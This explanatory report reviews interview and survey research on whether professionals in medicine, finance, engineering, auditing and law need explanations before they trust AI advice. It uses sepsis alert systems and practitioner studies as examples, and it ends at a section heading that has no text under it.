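# Explainability as a precondition for professional trust in AI-generated advice: evidence from practitioner interviews

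## What do explainability, trust and reliance mean in professional work?

Explainability, in artificial intelligence (AI), is the degree to which a system's advice can come with explanations that its users understand. It grew into a research field, explainable AI (XAI), as developers moved from programs whose rules a person could read to models that learn from data and whose workings nobody can read directly. Much of the interest rests on the belief that trust in AI requires explainability, which the abstract of a University of Sydney philosophy talk, *Trust, Explainability and AI* (2025), describes as a common claim.

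Doctors, nurses, lawyers, auditors and engineers often tell interviewers that they will rely on an AI recommendation only if they can see how the system reached it. Whether they are right depends partly on evidence and partly on what "trust", "rely" and "see how" mean, and researchers use these words in several different ways. A hospital alarm illustrates most of the differences.

### A sepsis alert

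Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. In December 2022, two emergency departments in San Diego began using COMPOSER, a neural network that estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours from laboratory results, vital signs, age, sex, other illnesses and current drugs. If the score passes a threshold, an alert listing the main factors behind the score appears when a nurse opens the patient's chart. The nurse can answer that she suspects no infection, that treatment or tests are already under way, or that she will notify the doctor immediately. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that nurses chose to notify the doctor in more than half of cases and closed only about 5.9% of alerts without answering.

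The hospital set the threshold so that the model would catch 80% of sepsis cases. In earlier tests at that setting, 20.1% of alerts were correct and the rest were false alarms.

Every nurse in the San Diego study saw the reasons for the alert, and Boussina and colleagues tested no version without them. Suppose a second nurse gets the same alert about the same patient without the reasons. The first nurse reads that fast breathing and high lactate (a blood value that often rises in severe illness) drove the score, while the second sees only that the risk is high. The first nurse might trust the alert more without being likelier to call the doctor, or she might be likelier to call without being likelier to call at the right times.

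### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), the starting point for much research on trust in XAI, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable to it. Reliance is a behaviour, acting on the advice. A nurse who expects the alert to help her trusts it, and she relies on it when she calls the doctor. Visser, Peters and colleagues, in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), define trustworthiness as the property of a system that justifies trusting it. For COMPOSER, that would include how often its alerts are right and whether they stay right for unusual patients.

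Explainability, trust and reliance can each occur without the others. A nurse may rely on alerts without trusting them much. She may expect most of them to be wrong but still call every time, because a call takes little effort, missing a case could be serious, and the hospital wants her to call. Another nurse may trust the alerts but have no time to act on them. Lee and See list lack of time, and effort that outweighs the benefit, as reasons why people don't use automation they trust.

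Trust can just as easily differ from trustworthiness. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports interviews with staff at Duke University's hospital about a different sepsis model, Sepsis Watch. The rapid response nurses spoke well of its accuracy, while emergency physicians trusted it less. Both groups were judging the same model, so its trustworthiness alone cannot explain the difference. The nurses had received data on the programme's success, which may explain some of it. Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of trust without trustworthiness. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

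Lee and See divide the grounds for trust into performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how its algorithms work and whether they suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it and whether people are using it as they intended). An explanation supplies information about process. A nurse who has seen alerts prove right month after month has grounds based on performance and might need no others, although Lee and See report that trust with a single basis tends to be fragile. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) similarly divides the sources of warranted trust into the system's reasoning and its observed behaviour.

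Trust depends partly on things that have little to do with the particular system. Visser and colleagues use Hoff and Bashir's 2015 distinction between dispositional, situational and learned trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust machines. Situational trust varies with circumstances, so the same nurse may rely on the alert more during a crowded night shift. Learned trust comes from what she has heard about this system and seen it do. An explanation on the screen mainly affects learned trust, and two nurses who read the same explanation can still trust the system to very different degrees because their trust differed beforehand.

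### When reliance is appropriate

More reliance is better only if the advice is right. Researchers therefore cross what the practitioner does with whether the advice was correct:

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The practitioner accepts it** | Appropriate reliance: the nurse calls the doctor about a patient who is developing sepsis | Overreliance: the nurse calls the doctor on a false alarm |
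| **The practitioner rejects it** | Underreliance: the nurse dismisses the alert and the patient is developing sepsis | Appropriate reliance: the nurse dismisses a false alarm |

If 20 of 100 alerts are right, about the rate in COMPOSER's earlier tests, a nurse who calls the doctor every time never underrelies but overrelies 80 times. A nurse who dismisses every alert is counted as relying appropriately 80 times but misses 20 patients. Neither has told a good alert from a bad one. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) adopt a definition of appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. They also warn that trust scores do not measure this ability. A user who highly trusts an accurate system can do well just by complying with all its advice.

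The table has two practical weaknesses. It counts both errors equally, although missing a sepsis case can be fatal while a needless call wastes only minutes. Boussina and colleagues found that 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital after the launch, compared with the 11.4% they would have expected without it. They compared periods before and after the launch without randomisation, but the result suggests that nurses can help patients by acting on alerts even when most are false. The second weakness is that a risk score is hard to classify as right or wrong. An alert that means "one chance in five" was not wrong just because the patient turned out to be well. Experiments avoid this problem by using cases where the researchers already know the answer.

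Lee and See describe three properties that trust needs to produce appropriate reliance. The first is calibration, meaning that trust matches what the system can do. A well-calibrated nurse, for example, expects about one COMPOSER alert in five to be right. The second is resolution, meaning that real differences in capability lead to differences in trust. The third is specificity, meaning that trust attaches to particular functions and moments instead of to the system as a whole. Calibration on average will not help the nurse decide about the patient in front of her, but the reasons for an alert might. If the alert lists low blood pressure and she knows that the cuff had slipped, she can dismiss it with some confidence. This is the hopeful case for explanations, and experiments test it by examining what professionals do with them.

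### What counts as an explanation

The reasons on the San Diego screen concern one output for one patient. Researchers call this a local explanation, as opposed to a global one, which describes how the model works across cases. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the explainable AI programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, lists this difference among the considerations for evaluating such systems.

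Information about the system as a whole also includes facts that do not explain any output, such as its training data, test accuracy and known limits. For COMPOSER, these would be the 80% and 20.1% figures and the fact that it marks a case "indeterminate" when the patient's data differ too much from its training data. A practitioner who asks to "understand the system" may want any of this information. One kind cannot replace another, because the nurse cannot learn from the reasons for a single alert that four in five alerts are false, or learn anything about this particular patient from the accuracy figure.

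Local explanations take several forms. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and physicians three of them, all for a model that estimates a ward patient's risk of death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours:

- A feature attribution gives each input a number for how far it pushed the prediction up or down. In one example, the concentration of oxygen the patient was receiving pushed the risk up most.
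- A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to differ for the prediction to change. With a slower heart rate and breathing, less added oxygen and higher blood pressure, the same patient would have dropped out of the top 5% of risk.
- A rule states conditions that are enough for the prediction. With lactate above 1.4, breathing rate above 20, heart rate above 92 and oxygen above 21%, changes to the other values were unlikely to bring the patient out of the high-risk group.

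All three are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure generates them after the model has been trained. An interpretable model does not need that procedure, because a person can follow the calculation itself. For example, a clinician using the Centor score for strep throat adds up points for a few signs, such as fever and the absence of a cough. Post-hoc explanations simplify the calculation and can misrepresent it. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the output. Even a faithful explanation has limits. Atf and Lewis (2025) note in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* that post-hoc methods generally do not describe causal relationships. "High lactate" on the alert means that lactate raised the score and is not a diagnosis.

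Newer designs complicate explanation further. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a version of COMPOSER that sends borderline scores to a language model, which lists possible diagnoses. The nurse gets an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model also finds signs of a suspected bacterial infection. A full explanation of that alert has to cover two models that work in quite different ways.

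### History: what physicians asked for around 1980

Professionals were asking for explanations of computer-generated advice well before today's AI systems. In the 1970s, researchers built expert systems, programs that stored specialist knowledge as if-then rules. The best known is MYCIN, a Stanford program that gave advice on treating infections. It produced its advice by chaining rules together, so it could display the ones it had used.

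Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians what consultation programs should be able to do. The physicians rated 15 statements from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions came first, at 1.42, and portability second, at 1.14. Never making a wrong diagnosis scored −0.45, and never making an error in treatment planning scored −0.25. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave its advice dogmatically, however accurate it was.

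The ratings do not fully support that conclusion. A physician can rate an ability as important and still be willing to use a program without it, and the questionnaire did not measure trust. The statements about error were also extreme. Someone can think it unreasonable to demand a program that is *never* wrong and still care a great deal about accuracy. The sample is another limitation, because 85 of the physicians had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 came from a group of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors whom the researchers had approached. The survey does show that the wish for explanations is old, and that these physicians rated explanation above everything else on the list.

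### Three readings of "precondition"

Teach and Shortliffe's conclusion treats explainability as a precondition in the ordinary sense, meaning that trust requires it, though it may not be enough on its own. A practitioner who trusts a system that gives her no explanation would be a counterexample. A nurse who calls the doctor because hospital policy requires it would not, because she shows only reliance. One counterexample would refute the claim about all practitioners, but a narrower claim, such as one about most physicians in high-stakes decisions, could still be true.

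A definition of trust can also settle whether trust requires explainability before anyone collects evidence. Lee and See quote what was then the most widely used definition, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, in which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor that party. By this definition, a nurse who must inspect the reasons for an alert before every call is monitoring the alert, and the more she needs to do so, the less she trusts it. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) start from a similar account, "trust as anti-monitoring", but still defend the claim that explainability fosters trust. Their argument relates the justification of a system's trustworthiness to the need to monitor it in use. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) reverses the usual order by proposing that people may need trust precisely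 because explanation is difficult. Lee and See had made a similar point about automation, that trust guides reliance when complete understanding is impractical.

On a second reading, explainability is sufficient for trust, but a practitioner could understand an explanation and still withhold trust. Some of the Duke physicians, for example, thought that Sepsis Watch gave blood cultures too much weight, and a clear explanation of the weighting would presumably have confirmed their doubts. More generally, *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) argues, as Visser and colleagues report it, that an explanation can expose problems that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Few people would defend the second reading outright, though a developer who adds an explanation and expects trust to follow is assuming something like it.

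The weakest reading is that explainability raises trust, which Kästner and colleagues call the explainability-trust hypothesis. Researchers can test it by comparing trust with and without explanations across many people. Finding no difference, or lower trust with explanations, would count against it. Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation in trust. The average also hides results that go the other way. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians' mean trust rating was 4.62 when the AI's advice came with feature contributions and 4.95 when they saw the Centor score. This comparison is imperfect because clinicians can work out the Centor score by hand.

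A correlation of 0.20 doesn't settle whether the first reading is true. It could arise if explanations slightly raised everyone's trust but nobody needed them, or if a minority of practitioners would trust no advice without an explanation and the rest did not care. Some practitioners may also mean the claim as a norm, that nobody *ought* to trust unexplained advice. Evidence that people can tell good systems from bad ones by other means would refute that norm, but the fact that some colleagues trust unexplained advice would not.

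### How interview studies work

Most of what researchers know about practitioners' conditions for trust comes from semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer asks every participant a prepared set of open questions and follows up on their answers. In a thematic analysis, researchers label passages of the transcripts with short codes, group the codes into themes, and check the themes against the transcripts. Often two people code the same material and discuss their disagreements. A theme might be that staff treat an alert as one more input to their own judgement, as *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts* found in England.

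The samples are small. *Bridging the Gap*, a review of AI decision support in clinical practice, lists a study by Schwartz and colleagues with 17 hospital clinicians in the United States and one by Strohm and colleagues with 24 participants in Dutch radiology. Samples of this size can show the range of people's reasons and the wording they use, but not what share of a profession agrees. The theory behind the questions can also affect the findings. Schwartz and colleagues found that "perceived understandability" influences trust, but they worked with a framework that already included it as a component of trust. The framework made this finding likely, though the clinicians may well have mentioned understandability unprompted.

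Interviewees also often talk about situations they have not been in. If a San Diego nurse said she would never act on an unexplained COMPOSER alert, she would be predicting her own behavior, since every alert she had seen came with reasons.

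## What do practitioners say they need before they rely on AI advice?

Many of the practitioners whom researchers ask about AI advice have limited experience of it. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, most of them from intensive care units and emergency departments. Although 35 of the 57 had never used AI in their clinical work, all rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases their trust.

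The 79% figure supports the weakest reading of "precondition", that explainability raises trust. Only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights, and Darla and colleagues infer from the gap between the two figures that trust depends more on transparency than on assumed reliability. That inference seems too strong, because someone can doubt that today's systems are reliable and independently think that understanding them helps.

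The unanimous vote for transparency is also hard to interpret, because nobody had to give anything up for it. On a separate list of six features, scored out of 5, the clinicians gave the highest mean rating to a system that does not disrupt their workflow (4.47), ahead of positive patient outcomes (4.35) and clear recommendations (4.14). Few of them can care more about workflow than about whether patients get better. Like the ratings that Teach and Shortliffe collected, these are a poor guide to which features people would give up.

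Darla and colleagues also asked whether respondents would trust AI recommendations for four kinds of patient. 75% would for stable ward patients, compared with 47% for ward patients who were getting worse, 44% for critically ill patients, and 44% for emergency patients without a diagnosis. The three lower figures did not differ significantly from each other. The four questions differed only in the kind of patient, so the quality of the explanation cannot account for the differences in trust.

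### What the Emory interviewees chose

Eleven clinicians also gave interviews and compared mock-ups of an alert from a tool in a clinical trial called PRECISE. Six were nurses, three were physicians and two were advanced practice providers, a group that includes nurse practitioners. The tool's algorithm identifies infected patients who may be more likely to survive if they receive a balanced salt solution instead of ordinary saline, and the alert suggests changing the fluid order.

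Ten of the eleven preferred an alert with "accept" and "reject" buttons to one that had already changed the order and left the clinician to cancel it. Seven preferred a longer alert with a rationale and a link to the research to a short one with neither, and two more wanted a short message with a link. The rationale was medical evidence for the treatment. It did not have to show how the algorithm had placed the patient in the group that benefits, as a feature attribution would try to do.

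Eight of the eleven also preferred the alert that did not mention AI. Darla and colleagues acknowledge that this preference is in tension with the unanimous vote for transparency. They also warn that each pair of mock-ups differed in several ways, so the choices can't be attributed to any one feature.

In interviews, clinicians often judged AI advice by whether it fitted their own reasoning. An emergency physician said that a black box (a system whose workings users cannot inspect) "needs to at least make logical sense" and described this approach as "trust, but verify". A nurse who trusted AI "50%" still worked through the reasoning independently and wanted to know who had entered the original data. A doctor can check whether advice makes medical sense without knowing how the model works.

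### Health professionals in Jordan and Romania

*Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and allied health staff at eight institutions. Some had encountered AI in imaging, patient records or alerts, while others were mainly imagining future tools. One general practitioner, who had never seen AI in a clinic, said, "I do not know what I would be trusting."

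These interviewees said they needed local validation, transparency, endorsement by their hospital and clear rules on liability. They were most concrete about local validation. A senior cardiologist wanted proof that a system "works safely in our patients and in our hospital". An infectious disease specialist pointed out that antibiotic resistance in Jordan differs from that in the United States, so a model trained on American prescribing could recommend the wrong drug. The reasons given for a single recommendation might look sensible without revealing that problem. A neurologist had no wish to understand the code but wanted to know what data the system had learned from, what it could not do and how to judge its outputs, which is mostly information about the system as a whole.

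Practitioners emphasised different concerns depending on their job. Doctors talked about legal responsibility, and a psychiatrist compared AI-assisted decisions under current Jordanian law to "standing on sand". Pharmacists worried about doses and interactions, including interactions with herbal remedies that patients never mention. Nurses often looked to their institution for assurance, and one oncology nurse would accept her hospital's verification in place of her own because "I cannot independently evaluate an algorithm". Seventeen of the 22 practitioners feared advice that was wrong but sounded confident, especially when junior staff used it.

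The substance of these quotations is probably more reliable than their exact wording. Seventeen interviews took place in Arabic, and the paper discusses a "metaphor of professional probation" in the cardiologist's remark that does not appear in the printed quotation.

Mihut, Pantea and colleagues (2026) surveyed 287 people in Romania for *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, and 87.8% said they would not trust an AI recommendation if they could not verify its underlying reasoning. Taken literally, this answer makes verifiable reasoning a precondition for trust. However, only 52.6% of respondents were dental professionals. The rest were lawyers, forensic physicians, healthcare administrators and patient representatives, many of whom would never use such a recommendation in their own work. This mix may matter less than it seems, since the groups did not differ significantly on this question.

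A bigger difficulty is that nearly every safeguard on the questionnaire was popular. Testing on diverse populations had 91.3% support, legal auditing of algorithms 90.8% and standard clinical protocols 89.1%. Another 74.0% said they would refrain from using AI if legal liability were unclear, so liability is a condition too. Support dropped for a safeguard that would burden the respondents themselves. Only 52.3% of dental professionals wanted dentists to need a certificate before using AI, compared with 78.9% of legal professionals. Demanding verifiable reasoning placed no such burden on respondents, and fewer than half of the sample were familiar with AI-based healthcare devices.

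### Finance, where people had to rank

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 people from banks, consultancies, AI vendors and similar firms, and asked each to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed. All had worked with AI systems for at least six months, on tasks such as credit scoring, money-laundering checks and searching internal documents. Not all of them were practitioners as this report uses the word, because five worked for AI vendors and several built systems or managed the projects that built them.

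Accuracy and compliance came first. Evite and colleagues call them "hygiene factors", meaning that a system without them is a liability however well people understand it. A participant from a bank's research business said that clients who got an inaccurate answer would never use the tool again. The paper calls ease of understanding a "gateway to adoption", because staff would not use a system nobody could explain to them, even if the institution approved it. Elsewhere, it describes accuracy, compliance and ease of understanding as three interdependent prerequisites. This differs slightly from the "gateway" account, because explainability now helps decide whether the employer deploys a system at all, rather than whether staff use one that has already been approved.

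The ranking also separates compliance from explainability, although the two overlap in practice. One participant, who certifies AI systems, said that a financial product without explainability would not get approval. Someone who holds this view and ranks compliance first is, in effect, also prioritizing explainability. Another participant attributed the need for explanation mostly to the regulator. That part of the demand may disappear where regulators ask fewer questions, which one vendor reported was the case in Asia.

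Practitioners sometimes ranked a factor low because they thought it was already taken care of, not because it was unimportant. One bank project manager put compliance last because the prototype already restricted the information it gave out. Another treated accuracy as secondary because the models his bank allowed were stable enough to count as a "solved problem". Evite and colleagues were therefore right to run no statistics on the rankings and to rely on the reasons people gave.

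Speed and cost usually ranked lower, though either could rule a tool out. One project manager said staff would rather type the text themselves than wait an hour for a model to answer. Financial crime investigators at one firm have to clear cases in one to three days. A developer noted that finding counterfactual explanations for a large model requires a very expensive search, so a firm might have to decide how much explanation it is willing to pay for.

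### Engineers and auditors

Mević and Krivić, in *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, reach the strongest conclusion in favour of explainability from the smallest sample. They interviewed four process engineers at the chip manufacturer Infineon for about 15 minutes each. The interviews were about AI that predicts a property of a product, such as the thickness of a thin film, from the machine's sensor data instead of measuring it. The engineers barely used AI in their daily work. All four called explainability essential, and Mević and Krivić describe it as a "gating condition" for trust and adoption.

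The published interview questions make that conclusion less surprising. One was "Would you like to know how AI systems make decisions?", and few engineers would say no. Another was what information about AI they needed in order to trust it, which presumes that information produces trust.

But the engineers also described needs other than explanation. One would first run the AI in parallel with the existing human-supervised procedure and compare the results. Others wanted defined limits, outside validation, measures of confidence and an automatic email when the system needed checking again. One suggested that several years of correct predictions could establish confidence in a black-box model. If a track record can do that, explainability isn't strictly a precondition, at least for that engineer.

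Auditors have a more specific need because they must leave a record that other people can follow. For *Towards Personalized Explanations for AI Systems*, Rebstadt, Remark and colleagues (2022) interviewed seven experienced audit professionals about AI in financial statement auditing, a field that had been slow to adopt it, and drew 18 requirements from the interviews. All seven interviewees mentioned that the system must suit the auditor's work, be understandable to expert third parties and meet documentation duties. The last two requirements come from the profession's ordinary rules. An international auditing standard, ISA 230, governs what auditors must document, and none of the interviewees cited a rule written specifically for AI.

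Only three of the seven interviewees mentioned accurate predictions. But Rebstadt and colleagues had set out to collect requirements connected with explainability, so this doesn't show that auditors care more about paperwork than about being right. For the same reason, the interviews could show what kind of explainability auditors want but could hardly have shown that they don't need it.

In a student thesis on auditors who already use AI, *Explainability and Transparency of AI in Auditing*, Golubovskij (2025) interviewed staff from firms including Deloitte, EY and Rabobank and concluded that the systems often give only surface-level explanations. The auditors could still use them as support under close oversight, but could not rely fully on their output. Surface-level explanations seem to have limited reliance on AI in these firms without preventing it, but a single student project is weak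 evidence.

### Judges

British judges raised the more basic problem of reliability, calling its present level a "non-starter" for some parts of their work. Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025), in *Interacting with AI at Work*, held three focus groups with 12 judges, five of them from the UK Supreme Court. The judges discussed AI in general, and several had tried it themselves. One had asked about a familiar case and received invented citations and a summary that reversed the decision, in language apparently taken from the case itself. Another had found Microsoft's Copilot very bad at summarising a group of documents.

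One judge proposed a research tool trained on authoritative judgments and statutes, with cross-references that let the user see at once that a source is genuine. The judge was asking for verifiability, meaning how easily a user can check that advice is correct. A judge who can open the cited case does not need to know how the system found it, and an explanation of how the system reached its answer would be of little use if the case did not exist.

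Professional roles also limit reliance on AI in ways that neither accuracy nor explanation would remove. Judges are personally responsible for everything that goes out in their name. Supreme Court judges typically write their own judgments, and one described using an assistant's research but then reading the cases directly. Judges who hear trials regarded finding the facts as their own work, since it can depend on who is telling the truth. Another judge found setting out settled facts on appeal extremely tedious and thought it a good task for AI. One participant could imagine society concluding that only a human may decide to take children from their family, even if AI would decide better. No explanation would satisfy someone who holds that view, because their objection isn't to the quality of the advice.

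Practitioners also raised confidentiality. One judge worried that a chatbot might not keep search histories private, and another replied that ordinary web searches carry the same risk. A pharmacist in Jordan was more troubled by the thought of medication histories on foreign servers. Neither group put confidentiality ahead of reliable advice, but both discussions covered AI in general, so a lawyer deciding whether to upload a client's file might well answer differently.

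Dhungel and Heine (2024), in *Cui bono?*, asked 20 judges in Germany more speculative questions, about AI in court proceedings by 2040 and whether AI decisions should take precedence over human ones if they were superior. The judges disagreed but leaned slightly towards a positive view of AI. To answer the second question, they had to assume that the AI was better, which removes the doubt that the British judges put first. The answers therefore concern the authority of judges more than what judges would need before relying on any system they might soon be given.

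### Where explainability comes first

The engineers, the auditors and the respondents in Mihut and colleagues' study put explainability at or near the top of their needs, and the researchers in all three studies had asked about it directly. When Evite and colleagues asked people to rank it against other priorities, accuracy and compliance ranked higher. When Solovey and colleagues asked judges more open questions about benefits and risks, the judges were more concerned about reliability than explainability.

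The interview questions can't explain all the differences in practitioners' answers, because the professions differ too. Auditors have to document their work for others, and process engineers have to find the fault when a prediction goes wrong. Still, a reader who saw only the studies about explainability would overestimate how often it is a practitioner's first concern.

### Trust that practitioners can withdraw

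People across these professions describe their trust in similar ways. In *How Managers Make Sense of AI Versus Human Advice*, a master's thesis based on interviews with 11 managers about AI in their decisions, Kohl (2026) calls this trust "conditional, task-specific, and reversible". The thesis deserves little weight alone, but the description fits the stronger studies well.

Trust is provisional in that people expect a system to earn it and go on earning it. The Jordanian cardiologist wanted proof first, and the Infineon engineer wanted a parallel run. The managers described the other direction, in which a single wrong or invented answer made them more cautious afterwards. It is also specific to the task, and tends to fall as the stakes rise:

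| Study | More willing to rely on AI | Less willing |
|---|---|---|
| Darla and colleagues | Stable ward patients | Critically ill patients |
| Abu Assab and colleagues | Flagging an abnormal heart tracing | Choosing a drug |
| Mević and Krivić | Routine measurements | Developing new production recipes |
| Solovey and colleagues | A £500 dispute over a used car | A prison sentence, or taking children into care |
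| Kohl | Summaries and first drafts | Strategy and decisions about people |

The tasks on the right differ from those on the left in their stakes, but many also call for more personal judgement, and their errors are harder to catch or undo. A clinician in Jordan explained the second row by saying, "Flagging creates a conversation. Prescribing closes it." One British judge was happy to leave extensions of time to AI because a mistake could be reversed. The pattern might therefore have as much to do with whether an error can be corrected as with how bad it would be.

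Some practitioners said the opposite. Darla and colleagues took five of their interviewees, all physicians or advanced practice providers, through the case of a 54-year-old man in septic shock. They were sceptical about using AI for the first fluids and for choosing antibiotics in an uncomplicated case, where a protocol already tells them what to do. They were more receptive to it later, for managing fluids over time, choosing drugs to raise blood pressure and deciding whether to start steroids, though often only if they trusted the data. The patient was gravely ill throughout, and they welcomed help more when the decision was harder. Five people are very few, but the reasoning is plausible, because advice is more useful to someone who doesn't already know the answer. A British judge likewise thought that human involvement made most sentencing for minor offences worse, because it let in individual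 preferences.

Practitioners also disagree about which tasks are low-stakes. Antibiotic selection was the most popular use of AI in the Emory survey, and Darla and colleagues count it among the lower-acuity uses suitable for early adoption. The infectious disease specialist in Jordan described inappropriate antibiotic advice as a patient safety catastrophe waiting to happen. If these two hospitals were told to start with low-stakes tasks, they would make different choices about using AI for antibiotic selection.

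Practitioners most consistently want the right to reject the AI's advice. An Emory nurse practitioner said that a clinician should be able to override a supportive tool. The Infineon engineers wanted a "copilot" that flags anomalies and leaves decisions to experts, and the managers insisted on making the final decision themselves. Explanations matter partly because they might help people use this right well, and practitioners' reasons for wanting explanations often relate to it.

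A formal right to override AI advice may be of little use to someone without the standing to exercise it. An intensive care nurse in Jordan described how hard it would be to challenge a doctor's order that rested on AI advice: "Nurses carry risk but not authority." Making advice easy to decline also has a drawback. Darla and colleagues note that clinicians may miss or postpone optional alerts, so the design clinicians prefer may not be the one that works best for patients.

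### What these samples can establish

Without interviews like these, a developer might not have guessed that an auditor wants explanations for an outside reader, or that a nurse would defer to her hospital's approval. Darla and colleagues heard no new themes after their tenth interview, and Abu Assab and colleagues heard none after their twentieth. This suggests that each team had found most of the reasons similar people would give if asked similar questions.

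The interview evidence doesn't show how common any reason is. Even if Infineon's four engineers had been a random sample, all four calling explainability essential would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with only about 40% of such engineers thinking so. None of the samples was random. Evite and colleagues found participants through their own network, social media and personal referrals. Mihut and colleagues sent invitations through professional bodies and could not calculate a response rate.

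A larger sample does not solve this problem. All 57 Emory clinicians endorsed transparency, but the published confidence interval of 94% to 100% accounts only for random sampling error. The clinicians were volunteers from one academic medical centre, and Darla and colleagues warn that people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to take part. They also disclose that several of the researchers work on the PRECISE trial, which supplied the tool behind the mock alerts, and that this could have led them to present such systems favourably.

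Clinicians looking at a mock alert also have no patient waiting and no other alerts to deal with. Professionals can easily tell an interviewer that they always check AI advice, and a conscientious one would be expected to say so. Kohl notes that the managers' accounts carry this risk. Darla and colleagues therefore describe their results as evidence of what clinicians find acceptable, not of what they would do. They suggest surveying the same clinicians again after the PRECISE tool goes into use, when at least some will have had to decide whether to accept its advice about a real patient.

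## Why do practitioners make their trust depend on an explanation?

Practitioners want explanations for different purposes, and information that serves one purpose may be useless for another. A doctor may want to check whether a recommendation suits her patient, while a recruiter may need to give a rejected applicant a reason. Both need the reasons for a particular recommendation, but someone who mainly worries that the system is unreliable might be content with evidence about its overall performance.

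### Checking the advice against the case

*Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* reports interviews with 20 British GPs, nurses, pharmacists and geriatricians about patients with several long-term conditions. Thirteen said that these patients often force them to work outside guidelines, which deal with one condition at a time. One GP described having ten minutes to weigh depression against kidney failure for a patient whose problem list might have 30 or 40 items. If an AI system recommended a drug for such a patient, the reasons for the recommendation might show whether the system had taken both conditions into account, but its average success rate would not.

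For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia. Six of them linked the need for explanation to the complexity of the patient or the decision. One nurse thought that advice about moving a patient to another bed needed less explanation than a diagnosis of pneumonia, which can look like chronic lung disease. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter most at the start and less as clinicians get used to a tool. The need to check advice against each case doesn't easily explain this decline, because even an experienced nurse meets patients unlike any she has seen. Early on, clinicians probably also rely on explanations because they haven't yet seen how often the tool is right.

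Clinicians also want to catch bad data. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) showed 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina a mock-up of a tool that predicts when treatment will stop suppressing the virus. One participant saw an entry for injection drug use in 2022 and asked, "when was this data point pulled from?" Others said that homelessness, lack of money or a hostile family can stop patients from taking their medicine, and wanted the model to account for these problems. Six of the British interviewees worried that GPs' records are too poorly coded for an AI system to analyse well.

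A clinician needs to see an entry and its date to notice that it is outdated, but she doesn't need to know how heavily the model weighed it. She can learn that a model never uses information about housing from a list of its inputs alone, which is the same for every patient.

Some of the HIV staff also wanted to use the weights to decide what to fix. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from lack of transport, he would work on transport first. But feature attributions do not identify causes, so they could not support that plan by themselves. Lack of transport might carry a large weight only because it tends to accompany poverty, and arranging lifts would then help less than staff might expect from the display.

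### Deciding what to do when the AI disagrees

One of the HIV clinicians would open the explanation only if the predicted risk differed from his own impression. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a rapid review, likewise cites two studies in which explanations became more important when the AI's conclusion might differ from the clinician's.

The same pattern appears in interviews about software that suggests diagnoses of rare genetic diseases from photographs of patients' faces. *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms* (Hallowell, Badger and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 people who build or work with such software, about half of them clinical geneticists. A data scientist expected clinicians to accept a result that fitted their other evidence, and said the interesting situation comes "when the face disagrees" with that evidence.

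Simple arithmetic shows why disagreement matters. Suppose a doctor is right in 80% of cases and an AI system in 90%, that there are only two possible diagnoses, and that their errors are independent. In 100 cases they will agree 74 times, and the shared answer will be right 72 times, so an explanation would add little. In the other 26 cases, the AI will be right 18 times and the doctor 8 times. Always siding with the AI would be sensible, but the doctor would still be wrong in nearly a third of the disagreements. A good explanation might help the doctor recognise some of the 8 cases in which the AI is wrong and their own diagnosis is right.

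*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) quotes the claim that a black box which contradicts a physician can leave her in a "rationally irresolvable situation". This claim seems too strong, since the track records in the example favour the AI by more than two to one. But real doctors rarely know such figures for the type of case in front of them, and doctors and AI systems may well find the same cases hard, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

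### Answering to other people

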